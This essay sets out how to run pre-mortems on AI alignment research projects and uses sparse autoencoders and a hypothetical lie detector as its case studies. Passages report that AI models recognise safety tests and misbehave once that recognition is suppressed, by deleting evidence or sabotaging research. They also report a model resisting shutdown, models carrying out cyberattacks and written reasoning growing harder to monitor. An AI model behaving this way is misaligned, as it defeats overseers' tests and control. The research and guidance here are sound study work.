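If participants haven't accepted the premise, they soon write that the code had a bug or that the detector missed too many planted lies, and the leader has to read the opening paragraph again. "It failed on the larger models" is a legitimate answer, because the proposal promised results only on open models. Others may argue that somebody would surely have used a tool this good. McDermott answers this kind of objection playfully, with a crystal ball that is always right about the failure but too cheap to show the reason for it.

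### The date, the people and the facilitator

The imagined date should fall after the adopter has faced the decision several times. Two years suits the lie detector, since the large developers release new models every few months. At six months, people could explain the failure by saying "they haven't got round to it yet", and at ten years they would blame changes in AI that nobody can foresee.

Some routes take longer than two years. The DeepMind team wants its work to have an impact within about ten years, and particularly values work that does so in two to five. A team with a ten-year route can set the date soon after the first link that depends on somebody else, and list what that person has not done by then.

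There is conflicting advice on when to hold the session. In the McKinsey podcast *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, the strategy professor Dan Lovallo says that companies hold pre-mortems after they have decided to go ahead. The exercise is meant to reduce the risks, not to reopen the decision, and this changes people's incentives. Presumably people criticise a project more freely when their criticism can't lead to them losing their jobs.

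A research team could hold the session earlier, while the plan is still a draft, because if the route has no one to adopt the results, the best remedy may be a different project. The team could also promise that nobody will decide the project's future in that meeting.

Everyone who will do the work should attend. Tim Koller, a partner at McKinsey and the podcast's other guest, would also include someone who thinks differently. He describes a company that announced a big transformation programme and expected investors to welcome it. Its share price fell 7% because nobody involved in the planning had asked what an investor would look for.

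For the no-effect premise, the most useful person to add is someone who resembles the adopter. Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, in *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, used a written pre-mortem at five American veterans' health facilities, partly to involve the programme's recipients before it began. Balis and colleagues went further in a Montana project, where seven of the nine planners were county agents, who choose and deliver programmes locally, and the other two were researchers. Balis and colleagues also advise keeping such groups below ten people.

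The four lie detector researchers should have at least one tester in the room. Somebody who left a developer's testing team last year would do. If every reason on the finished list is about the research rather than daily work at the developer, the wrong people were in the room.

Lovallo insists that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. The ideal facilitator has no stake in the project and enough standing to keep order. In a small research group, the champion is usually the principal investigator, who wrote the proposal and may also write the other members' references. A colleague from a nearby group is a better choice, and the two groups can swap facilitators.

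Klein has the project manager read out the first reason, which is compatible with Lovallo's advice as long as the manager is not also in charge. This is risky, though, because employees turn towards whatever the most senior person seems to think, which is why Koller compares them to sunflowers. If the principal investigator opens with "we never spoke to anyone who would use this", the others can safely be blunt, but an opening such as "the paper could have been clearer" may set a polite tone for the next hour. Private writing helps because the others have already written down their reasons.

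### From private lists to a pass along the links

Recommended session lengths range from under half an hour (McDermott) to an hour (the National Weather Service summary) to a half or full day (Lovallo, who also has companies work out how to reduce each risk). An hour is enough for a route with five links if the team works out most of the remedies later.

The session starts with silent writing. McDermott allows two minutes and the National Weather Service three, but five seems reasonable here because the premise that the project had no effect takes longer to absorb. The leader asks for every reason that comes to mind and sets no quota.

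Scientific American's *How to Avoid Business Disasters with Behavioral Science* recommends that people give their reasons anonymously, whereas in Klein's version they read out their own. Klein thinks team members feel valued when they point out a weakness that nobody else has mentioned, and they can't get credit for an anonymous card. But a doctoral student may not want to say openly that the supervisor's favourite method is too slow to use. When one person in the room controls the others' careers, the facilitator should collect the cards, shuffle them and read them out. In a team of four, people will guess who wrote each card anyway, so it helps to add a few cards from people outside the team.

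If people do read out their own reasons, the facilitator writes them where everyone can see them. McDermott rejects answers such as "budget, time, or management" as too general. In a session about research impact, the equivalents are "lack of buy-in", "incentives" and "poor communication". To get reasons the team can act on, the facilitator can ask who did or failed to do what, and in which month. "Lack of buy-in" might become "the head of testing saw our demo in March 2028 and asked how often it raises false alarms, and we had never measured that."

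Nobody should offer solutions at this stage. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* warns that they distract people from looking for problems. Researchers are especially prone to this because they enjoy solving problems, and twenty minutes on a clever way to speed up the detector will feel productive. A list with four reasons and a page of engineering ideas is a sign that the group switched to solving problems.

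Once the free list is complete, the facilitator goes through the written route link by link. At link 3, the facilitator asks, "Everything before this link held, and the route failed here. What happened?" Balis and colleagues suggest a similar pre-mortem for health programmes, organised around reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. The prompts come after the free list because they steer people. If the session began with the links, people would be unlikely to mention a failure that the written route had left out.

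This pass also shows what the team doesn't know. If the team lists nine reasons for link 1 and only one for link 4, most likely nobody in the room has ever watched a developer decide whether to delay a launch, rather than link 4 being nine times safer. The team should write "we don't know how this decision works" beside the link and find somebody to ask.

### One inside cause for each outside cause

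*Problems with Premortems* found that people tend to blame outside causes. To counter this, the adapted session adds a rule that the team must write down at least one cause that lies with the team for every one that lies with somebody else.

| Outside cause | Cause within the team's control |
|---|---|
| The developer did not let outside code read the activations of unreleased models | We chose a method that needs activations before asking what access we could get |
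| Managers launched the model despite a flag | We never agreed with them how strong a reading would have to be to delay a launch |
| The developer moved to a new type of model | We never estimated what it would cost to adapt the detector |
| The regulator chose a different test | We published four months after its consultation closed |

The Alliance for Decision Education instead advises people to discard any scenario they can't control, such as a natural disaster. That advice works for an earthquake, but the outside causes in the left-hand column of the table are some of the most useful information in the session. A team that struck out "the developer did not let outside code read the activations" would keep building a tool that nobody can run.

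In Intent HQ's *How to make better decisions*, a worksheet adapted from professional poker, each person lists three to five causes within the team's control and three to five that come from luck or other people's decisions. This guarantees a balance from the start, but it sets a quota of six to ten reasons per person and separates the outside causes from the related inside ones. Pairing them up afterwards is slower but keeps them connected. Nobody has tested either approach against an ordinary pre-mortem.

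The rule can produce silly answers, such as "We should have persuaded the government to change the law," which is not within the control of four researchers. If the team can't find a sensible cause of its own to pair with an outside one, it can nearly always list its choice of a route that depended on the outsider involved. Sometimes the risk of depending on them was worth taking. If the same outsider appears beside five different causes, the team should probably look for another adopter.

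### The surprise test

Murphyjitsu is a variant of the pre-mortem from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning. It is taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The name combines Murphy's law (anything that can go wrong will) with jujitsu. In the blog post *Hammertime Day 10*, alkjash (2018) describes the steps. The planner makes a plan, then imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed. If this would shock the planner, the exercise is finished. If not, the planner imagines the most likely way for the plan to fail, defends against it, and repeats the exercise.

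It adds a question about surprise to Klein's version. For the lie detector, the question would be "How surprised would you be to learn, in December 2028, that nothing had changed?" People answer intuitively before they start reasoning, and Xu treats a quick answer as a sign that it came from intuition. The question is a good check on a proposal because a researcher who has just written three confident pages on impact may realize that they wouldn't be surprised at all.

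Intuition is more reliable in areas where a person has more experience. Xu points out that people predict the bounce of a ball very well and the motion of a satellite badly, and that someone who has lived in one culture will misread people from another. A researcher who has submitted twenty papers can judge well whether this one will be finished on time, but may have no experience of how a company decides to launch a product. Low surprise at a failure of link 1 is therefore a real warning, while high surprise at a failure of link 4 could just reflect ignorance.

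The repeat-until-shocked rule works well for plans that somebody can make nearly certain, such as submitting an essay on time, but not for research. Suppose "shocked" means the team gave failure a chance of 5% or less. If the route has five links, each would need about a 99% chance of holding, since 0.99⁵ is roughly 0.95. Four researchers can't be 99% confident of what another organisation's managers will do, however much they prepare.

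Even a large improvement to the route would leave the team far from shocked if the project had no effect. At 80% per link, the detector's route has a 33% chance of working. Suppose the team recruits a second developer, whose links 3 to 5 hold or fail independently of the first developer's. The chance that at least one developer's route works rises to about 49%. That is a large gain for a few meetings, but no effect is still slightly more likely, at about 51%.

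A team that follows the rule literally can keep patching its plan forever, or talk itself into feeling shocked so that it can stop. It could also abandon the project for a safer one, although a one-in-three chance of making dangerous models easier to catch may be well worth a year's work. The rule was designed for plans that ought to succeed, but some research is worth doing even though it will probably fail.

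Practitioners have run into the same difficulty. Xu calls infinite surprise the optimistic stopping point, but in practice stops when failure would be surprising enough to feel comfortable going ahead. One reader of alkjash's post could never reach the point where failure would be shocking, because running out of energy was always a likely cause, and settled for making plans as failproof as possible. Another reader expected plans to fail sometimes, but would be very surprised if the cause was anything other than a reason already predicted, an explicit assumption that turned out to be false, or a rare catastrophe.

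This last version suits research best, because it depends on whether the reason for a failure would be surprising, not on whether the failure would be. The lie detector team can stop when new rounds produce only reasons that are already on the list, and when it has either acted on each serious one or knowingly accepted it. The team can then have done the exercise properly even if it wouldn't be surprised to find that nothing changed.

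The team can also compare links by how surprising each one's failure would be. Each person writes down, from 0 to 10, how surprised they would be if only link 1 had failed, then only link 2, and so on. The next month's effort should go to the links with the lowest scores. A wide spread of scores on one link suggests that somebody knows something the others don't.

A team can pass this test lazily by seeing that its plan will probably fail and shrugging it off, which Alkjash calls "Welp Mentality". Researchers do this when they say that most research has no impact, which may well be true as a statistic. The facilitator should ask which of the listed reasons the team is accepting and why it isn't worth fixing.

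### Doing it alone

A doctoral student with no team can still do most of this. Nanda (2021), in *When you already know the answer*, describes the central step, which is to assume that the plan has failed and let intuition fill in the reason. Nanda had been preparing hard for every possible question in a job interview, but when Nanda imagined the interview going badly, the obvious reason was nerves. More preparation wouldn't have fixed that, so it made sense to work on relaxing.

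A student can write the route and the premise as above and leave them overnight. The next morning, the student imagines a friend asking, two years from now, "Did anyone ever use that detector?" and writes down the first answer that comes to mind. Alkjash finds it easier to predict other people's failures than one's own, and suggests pretending that somebody else made the plan. The student then goes through the links in the route and, for each cause of failure outside the project, writes down one inside it.

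A list written by one person will reflect that person's blind spots. Scientific American advises anyone working alone to ask a couple of colleagues or friends for help. The student should show these helpers the route and the premise but not the student's own list of reasons, because helpers who see the list will mostly agree with it. If the student's solo list contains only things they already intended to fix, they should ask someone else.

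### The reverse question

The session can end with the opposite premise, in which participants imagine that it is December 2028 and the detector did change something, then explain what happened. Intent HQ calls this a backcast and recommends it alongside the pre-mortem to balance the view of people who are pessimistic or underconfident.

AI safety researchers have answered a much broader version of this question. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe from AI, and to say what the community had done. According to the summary, their answers concentrated on technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset among researchers, sensible regulation and building a basic science of AI. These answers are reasonable for a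 whole field, but a single project could fit under any of them without anyone ever adopting its results.

The project's version therefore needs to be as specific as the no-effect premise. For example, it might state that a developer delayed a launch in October 2028 because of the detector. Participants then explain who ran the detector, how those people had heard of it, what they stopped doing to make time for it, and who agreed to the delay. People usually tell the early part of such a story fluently and then say "somehow" or "eventually". The facilitator should mark the step on the route that they were describing when they said it.

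The story may also depend on someone the team had not thought of. Perhaps a former student joined the testing team and brought the detector along, or an insurer started asking for the readings. If that sounds more plausible than the written route, the team should rewrite the route around that person and set a deadline for contacting them.

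## Ways a technically successful alignment project can change nothing

Once the team has finished its free list and its pass along the links, it can compare its reasons with the ones that have stopped other projects. The checklist comes late, like the prompts for each link, so that it doesn't steer people. The facilitator asks the seven questions below one at a time, and the team adds any reasons it missed.

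| Cause | Question to ask before the work starts |
|---|---|
| The metric did not track the goal | If this number improved by half, what could somebody do that they can't do now? |
| A simpler method did as well | How well could a competent person do in a week without our method? |
| The result did not carry over to frontier models (the most capable ones at the time) | Which step relies on something that only small or older models have? |
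| Models changed before anybody used it | What would the next model have to do differently for this to stop working? |
| No adopter existed, or adoption cost too much | What would the adopter have to pay or rebuild, and would we do it in their place? |
| The decision turned on something else | Which result would change the decision, and has the person who makes it agreed to that? |
| The same thing would have happened anyway | Who would do this if we didn't, and how much later? |

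The questions come from working backwards through the cases below, so they probably fit those cases better than they will fit the next one.

### The metric did not track the goal

Researchers usually compare a new design with the previous one. If it scores better, they publish it, and another group tries to beat the score. This can go on for years before anyone checks whether a better score serves the purpose of the work.

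Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations at one point in a text as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern, and the f in front of it is that pattern's strength in this text. Nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one idea a person could name. They judged a design by how small its error was for a given number of active patterns.

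In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The standard training method penalises active patterns to keep their number low, but the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the patterns it uses. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the team's paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced a design that fixed this. One part of the network detects which patterns are present, another estimates their strength, and the penalty applies only to the first part. The new design needed about half as many active patterns to reach a similar error, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper.

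The team could measure the error, but nobody had a list of the true ideas inside a language model to check the dictionary against. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent six months on the method after an influential Anthropic paper and learned little about whether it could make activations readable in general.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues eventually asked a version of the first question in the table. If sparse autoencoders were going to help with a goal as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which sparse autoencoders ought to have an advantage.

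### A simpler method did as well

They settled on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A classifier had to flag a harmful request even inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. It also had to avoid flagging harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

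The team compared the sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations and one of the least compute-intensive tools in the field. They expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar examples, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team worried that the comparison was unfair because its autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

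In another experiment, which bears directly on the 2024 metric, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples, so the approximation apparently left out some of the information the task needed, even though its error had looked small.

This result came from one task on one model with nine billion parameters, and Smith and colleagues write that no single negative result should count for much. They cut the work back because other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in niche settings. Smith and colleagues argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be this hard to find a task where it beats the alternatives.

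Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Sparse autoencoders looked promising at first for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers' informal account, describes how they repeatedly saw an improvement that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so it isn't fully independent evidence. But the researchers had put work into the method and admit they wanted it to win, so they had little reason to invent negative results.

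Anyone could have trained a linear probe in early 2024. The comparison in the table would have taken the team only a week and might have saved it months.

The team still saw a use for sparse autoencoders, which had helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as internal signals that mark whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The autoencoders also exposed a flaw in the harmful-intent experiment. The harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets with different formatting, including whether a prompt ended in a bracket, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. It recommends using a sparse autoencoder for open-ended exploration and building a dataset if researchers already know what they want to find.

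Work on sparse autoencoders continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include a new variant from researchers in its fellowship programme, who call the method "a valuable tool". But Anthropic's priorities were changing too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards other ways of describing how models think.

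Lindsey's reasons for this are different from those of the team that gave up on the same method. One is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking". Another is that the simplest alternative to interpretability, reading the model's written reasoning, may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

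In 2025, the DeepMind team could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown by reading its written reasoning. If future models write down less of the reasoning behind their actions, that approach will stop working and tools that read activations will become more valuable. A method that performs worse than a simpler one today may still be worth building for this reason. The team should include this prediction in its route to impact, for example "we expect reading the reasoning to fail on models released after mid-2028", so it can later check whether it was right.

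### The result did not carry over to frontier models

Researchers outside the large companies mostly work on small, openly available models. A method can depend on some property of those models without anybody noticing, because every model in the study has it.

Many interpretability methods explain how a model gets from a prompt to the next word. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, choosing each one partly at random and adding it to the input for the next. Researchers can't trace an effect mathematically back through those random choices as they can through a single step. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that standard techniques often break on such models, and that most existing ones struggle with long reasoning and with models that act as agents. A technique that correctly explained a small model in 2023 may therefore be no use to a team testing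 an agent.

The DeepMind team doesn't count very small language models, or models trained to misbehave, as generally useful settings for exploration, because it thinks they are too likely to have quirks of their own. It still accepts projects that use them if there is a convincing case for a link to the real goal.

Passing this test is not enough, though. Sparse autoencoders scaled to frontier models without breaking, but their usefulness there came into question.

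A result can also be useful without carrying over to every future model. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on the AI safety community's strategy, describes a plan from 2024 in which alignment techniques only had to work on AI systems able to double or triple research productivity. Those systems would then help solve the harder problems. The lie detector team should name the specific models its detector has to work on, rather than writing "frontier models", which will refer to different models by the time the project ends.

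### Models changed before anybody used it

Alignment researchers often build a test around something that current models do. If later models stop doing it, or learn to recognise the test, the test may still run perfectly but provide no useful information.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its 2025 report on testing that model before release, documents this in detail. One set of tests put the model in 100 invented situations that tempted it to misbehave. In one, it worked for a company that had shared confidential techniques with students, and it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody would log the deletion. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The situations closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which probably made them easier to recognize.

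To find out how much this mattered, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent "this is a test". They got some by taking the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and others from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model worked through the tests.

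Pushing the model along each of the 14 directions tested made it mention tests less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, usually in 5% or fewer of the situations and in 8–9% at most. Pushing along ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not simply a result of disturbing the model.

The usually quoted 8% is therefore the highest result from several attempts, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic notes that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning in some cases. Even at 8%, the newer model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same situations.

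Other tests moved less:

| Test set | Mentioned a test, no intervention | Misbehaved, no intervention | Misbehaved, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time in tests of research sabotage. Recognising tests seems to explain part of the improvement between the two models, and real changes in behaviour probably explain the rest.

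The problem soon came up again with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it did not report full results from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing somebody for a crime, because the model had recognised them as tests too often for the company to trust the results.

A test can also stop being useful because models improve. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model's written reasoning matched its real motives relied on subtle kinds of misbehaviour. Recent models rarely misbehaved in those ways, so the tests no longer produced meaningful results. Researchers had published some of these tests only earlier the same year, and a major developer had adopted them, which is further than most research gets.

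The lie detector team plans to be judged in December 2028, and developers will release many models before then. The team could list its assumptions about a model, such as "it represents a false statement differently from a true one" and "it doesn't behave differently when we are measuring it", and check them against each major release. The second assumption would already have failed in 2025.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit also shows research influencing practice by an unplanned route. During the model's training, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on it, which they used to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features that had grown most on the misbehaviour tests related to fake or fictional content. Although the autoencoder gave an incomplete account of the model, the researchers made test recognition the main subject of the audit partly because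 of this finding. Their other reason was that the model mentioned tests more and more often as training went on.

This doesn't contradict the DeepMind team's point that a simpler method suppressed the recognition just as well, because finding a problem is a different task from fixing it. In early 2024, nobody could have named this use for sparse autoencoders, and a strict reading of the checklist would have counted heavily against them. A reviewer using the checklist can therefore wrongly reject a project, especially an exploratory one.

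### No adopter existed, or adoption cost too much

Some methods work but require somebody else to rebuild a product around them. Researchers tend to underestimate how much effort this takes because they never have to do it themselves.

The clearest case in interpretability is the attempt to build models that are understandable by design, instead of training an ordinary model and trying to decipher it afterwards. If this worked cheaply, it would remove much of the need for sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports some progress, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. That judgement comes from a team that favours a different approach, and costs can fall. Unless they do, a developer would need a strong reason to train its most important product in a new and more expensive way.

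The cost of a method matters even when the researchers and the adopter work for the same company. When the DeepMind team studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown, it started by reading the model's written reasoning, partly because methods that examine activations were expensive to apply to such a large model. These were interpretability researchers with the access and expertise to use those methods. A testing team without either would need even more persuading to adopt them.

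Suppose that checking every answer with the lie detector adds 2% to the cost of running a model. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on running its models would pay an extra $100 million a year, which somebody would have to approve. (The 2% and the $5 billion are invented.) If the developer needs the detector only before a launch, and runs it on 50,000 test answers, the cost is trivial. The proposal is for use "before release", so the team should design for that use and measure its cost. It should also count the hours somebody would spend investigating false alarms, which may matter more than the computing bill.

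### The decision turned on something else

An accurate measurement can reach the right person without changing what they do. People who launch products also weigh competitors, customers and deadlines, so a safety result may be only one of many considerations.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows how a successful project could fail to affect a launch. Suppose an outside team had found that the model misbehaved in 8% of situations once it stopped recognising tests, and had hoped this would delay the launch. The obvious comparison was Claude Sonnet 4, which customers were already using and which scored about 11%. If a new model only has to be no worse than the old one, the new model passes. This is a guess about Anthropic's reasoning, but its system card makes this comparison repeatedly, and a team that had assumed the standard was zero would have misjudged the effect of its result.

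The retrospective *Have we already lost?* gives a broader example. Part of the 2024 plan was to buy time through conditional commitments, in which a developer promises to pause or add safeguards if a model turns out to be dangerous enough. These promises need a test for danger, so people in the community pushed for talented researchers to work on evaluations. They also hoped that alarming results would create the political will for stronger rules. The retrospective says that the community put a great deal of effort into this plan, and that many of its governance and policy ideas then failed. Without a working commitment, a good evaluation can produce an alarming result that nobody has to act on.

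The opening part of the retrospective supports this explanation only loosely, because it doesn't identify a particular evaluation that worked and then made no difference. It does identify a weak step in the community's overall plan, which was to buy time, use AI systems to do useful research, and convert that research into technical and policy solutions. The author says the last step received the least effort and that many people hoped to "wing it".

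One reader replied that this was really the plan of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in AI safety had worked to keep different plans possible. If so, its failures are weaker evidence about alignment research in general. Another reader objected to defining defeat as the future moving outside the community's control, since other people might still steer it well. The author answers no to the question in the title, and says hands-on alignment work on current models is going better than expected.

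The team should ask the developer's head of testing what lie detector reading would delay a launch. A common and honest answer is "It would depend," and the team can then ask what caused the last delay. If every delay in the past two years came from a security flaw or a missed performance target, the detector's route to impact depends on the developer changing how it makes decisions, and the proposal should include that change as a link.

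### The same thing would have happened anyway

A developer may use a project's result and the risk may fall, but the project changed nothing if both would have happened without it. This is hard to notice because the project appears to have succeeded.

The bracket problem in DeepMind's data is a small example. Sparse autoencoders exposed the formatting differences, and the team corrected them. But Smith and colleagues think the autoencoders may only have saved time, since the team could plausibly have found the differences with simpler methods, which Kantamneni and colleagues had shown could be similarly effective.

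The same reasoning applies to whole projects. Suppose the lie detector reaches a developer's testing team in March 2028, and another group would have supplied an equally good one in July. The project's effect is four months of earlier use. That could be very valuable if the developer would otherwise have launched a dishonest model in May, and worth almost nothing if it launched no model in those months.

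The no-effect premise doesn't bring out this cause, because it states that no developer has used the detector. The facilitator can add a short second premise:

> It is 1 December 2028. The developer runs a lie detector on every model before launch, and would have done so even if you had never started your project. Who else built one?

If several people immediately write down the same rival group, the team should find out what that group is doing. The team might then join that group or work on something it is neglecting, such as how often the detector raises false alarms. The DeepMind team thinks easy discoveries are more common in little-explored topics, and says that in late 2025 it was much easier to have a large impact by working on the interpretability of reasoning models than on sparse autoencoders. Access also affects whether someone else would do the work. Hardly anybody outside Anthropic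 could have examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so if the company's own researchers had not done it, probably nobody would have.

### How often research goes unused

These cases can't show what share of alignment projects change nothing, or whether a bad metric is a more common reason than the lack of an adopter. They come from retrospectives on prominent work, and they were chosen for how well they illustrate a cause. The DeepMind team could publish a long account of its disappointment with sparse autoencoders because many researchers were using them. Small teams seldom write a retrospective when they stop working on a tool that nobody adopted.

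To get a base rate, somebody would have to start from a complete list of papers. For example, they could take every alignment paper from one 2023 conference and find out which ones a developer or regulator had used by 2026. Citations would not show this, and some developers would refuse to say.

Medical researchers have measured how often promising discoveries lead to treatments. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) identified 101 papers, published in leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly claimed their discovery promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a positive result. Five had been licensed for clinical use, and doctors were using only one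 of them extensively.

Alignment results should be used at a higher rate than medical ones. A drug needs years of trials and a regulator's approval, but a developer can start using a new test the week it reads the paper. Many alignment researchers also work for the companies that would use their results. But the medical study only counted whether results were used, and a result can be used without making anyone safer.

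The lie detector team put its own chance of success at 33%, and it should be able to explain why that is so much higher than the one in 101 for the medical papers. The medical researchers presumably believed in their routes too. Still, the two fields are so different that one in 101 is not the right estimate for the team either.

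## Asking outsiders to attack the route before work starts

The lie detector team could answer all seven questions in the checklist and still not know how a developer decides to delay a launch. An outsider who has seen such a decision made can explain how it happens, and has no stake in the team's plan. The best time to ask is between the insiders' session and the first experiment, when the team knows which links it can't judge and hasn't yet spent the grant.

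### Four kinds of critic

| Critic | Sees best | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the adopting team, such as a former pre-release tester | Links 3 and 4: time, access, and who really decides | Problems the developer doesn't have yet |
| Sceptic of the research agenda | Link 2, and whether the approach leads anywhere | Modest uses that fall short of the agenda's ambitions |
| Expert in the cheapest rival method | Whether a day's work would do as well | Cases where the cheap method will stop working |
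| AI model | Link 1: weak experiments and missing comparisons | How one particular organisation makes decisions |

If the team can afford only one critic, it should choose the former tester, because links 3 and 4 are the ones the team knows least about. A tester might know things that are unlikely to appear in a paper, for example that every check has to finish overnight, or that a single manager approves all access to an unreleased model's activations.

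The expert in the rival method can run a test as well as write an opinion. For the lie detector, the cheapest rival method is questioning the model and reading its written reasoning. The team could pay the expert to spend a day on its planted lies and see how many the expert catches. If the expert catches 90%, a busy testing team will see little reason to adopt a detector that catches 95%.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that such contests disadvantage methods that read a model's internals, because those methods have overhead that their rivals don't. The work that survives is then the work that beat the baseline rather than the work that produced understanding. That is a fair complaint if the goal is understanding, but an adopter who wants to catch lies will make the comparison anyway. If the route assumes that the baseline will fail on later models, the team should tell the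 expert, who can then attack that forecast.

### Sceptics and devil's advocates

A team that can't find a sceptic may ask a colleague to be a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan whatever they think of it.

Management researchers tested this from the 1970s onwards, mostly on business cases. In Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants proposed strategies for a company. Some worked from an expert's analysis alone, while others also received either a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, which contrasts the original plan with a rival built on opposite assumptions. The material came in writing or on videotape, so participants could not argue with the advocate.

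*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that earlier research found both techniques improved group performance compared with relying on the expert. Schwenk published a meta-analysis of that research in 1990. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 25 groups worked on a complex, poorly defined planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than the groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

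None of this shows that an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared the two, and Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, about how much compensation somebody should receive. Each participant read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as other people's. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some conditions a third, B, argued for a high one. B's arguments were the same whether participants believed that B meant them or learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted these and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

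Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in similar earlier work, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their study compared how a real dissenter and three devil's advocates affected the quantity and quality of people's solutions. One advocate privately held the assigned position, one privately disagreed with it, and the third's private view was unknown. The real dissenter did better than all three.

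The most useful result for a research team is that even the advocate who privately agreed with the assigned position did worse. Playing a role seems to have weakened the argument's effect, even though the person believed it. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. A team that finds a genuine sceptic should therefore not introduce them as "our devil's advocate for today". Nemeth's explanation is also a reason to let the critic respond to the team's reply.

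These findings are consistent because they come from different comparisons. An assigned critic worked better than an unopposed expert, and a real dissenter worked better than an assigned critic. The participants judged business cases and compensation claims that were not their own, so the size of either advantage for a research plan is unknown. If no real sceptic is available, assigning a colleague to the role is still better than having no critic.

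### Choosing and paying critics

A team that picks its own critics will tend to pick people it likes. The colleague who ran the insiders' session could choose the critics instead, or each critic could name somebody who would disagree even more strongly.

The critic should have no stake in whether the project goes ahead. This rules out future co-authors and anybody hoping for a job on it, who would gain from approval, as well as competitors for the same grant, who would gain from rejection. A sceptic who has publicly attacked the agenda has a reputation to protect, but that is usually tolerable because everybody knows about it.

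The simplest payment is a flat fee, agreed beforehand and paid on delivery whatever the critic concludes. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put the cost of their human experts' time at $119 an hour in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models design experiments. At that rate, three critics working four hours each would cost about $1,400, which is little compared with four people's salaries for a year.

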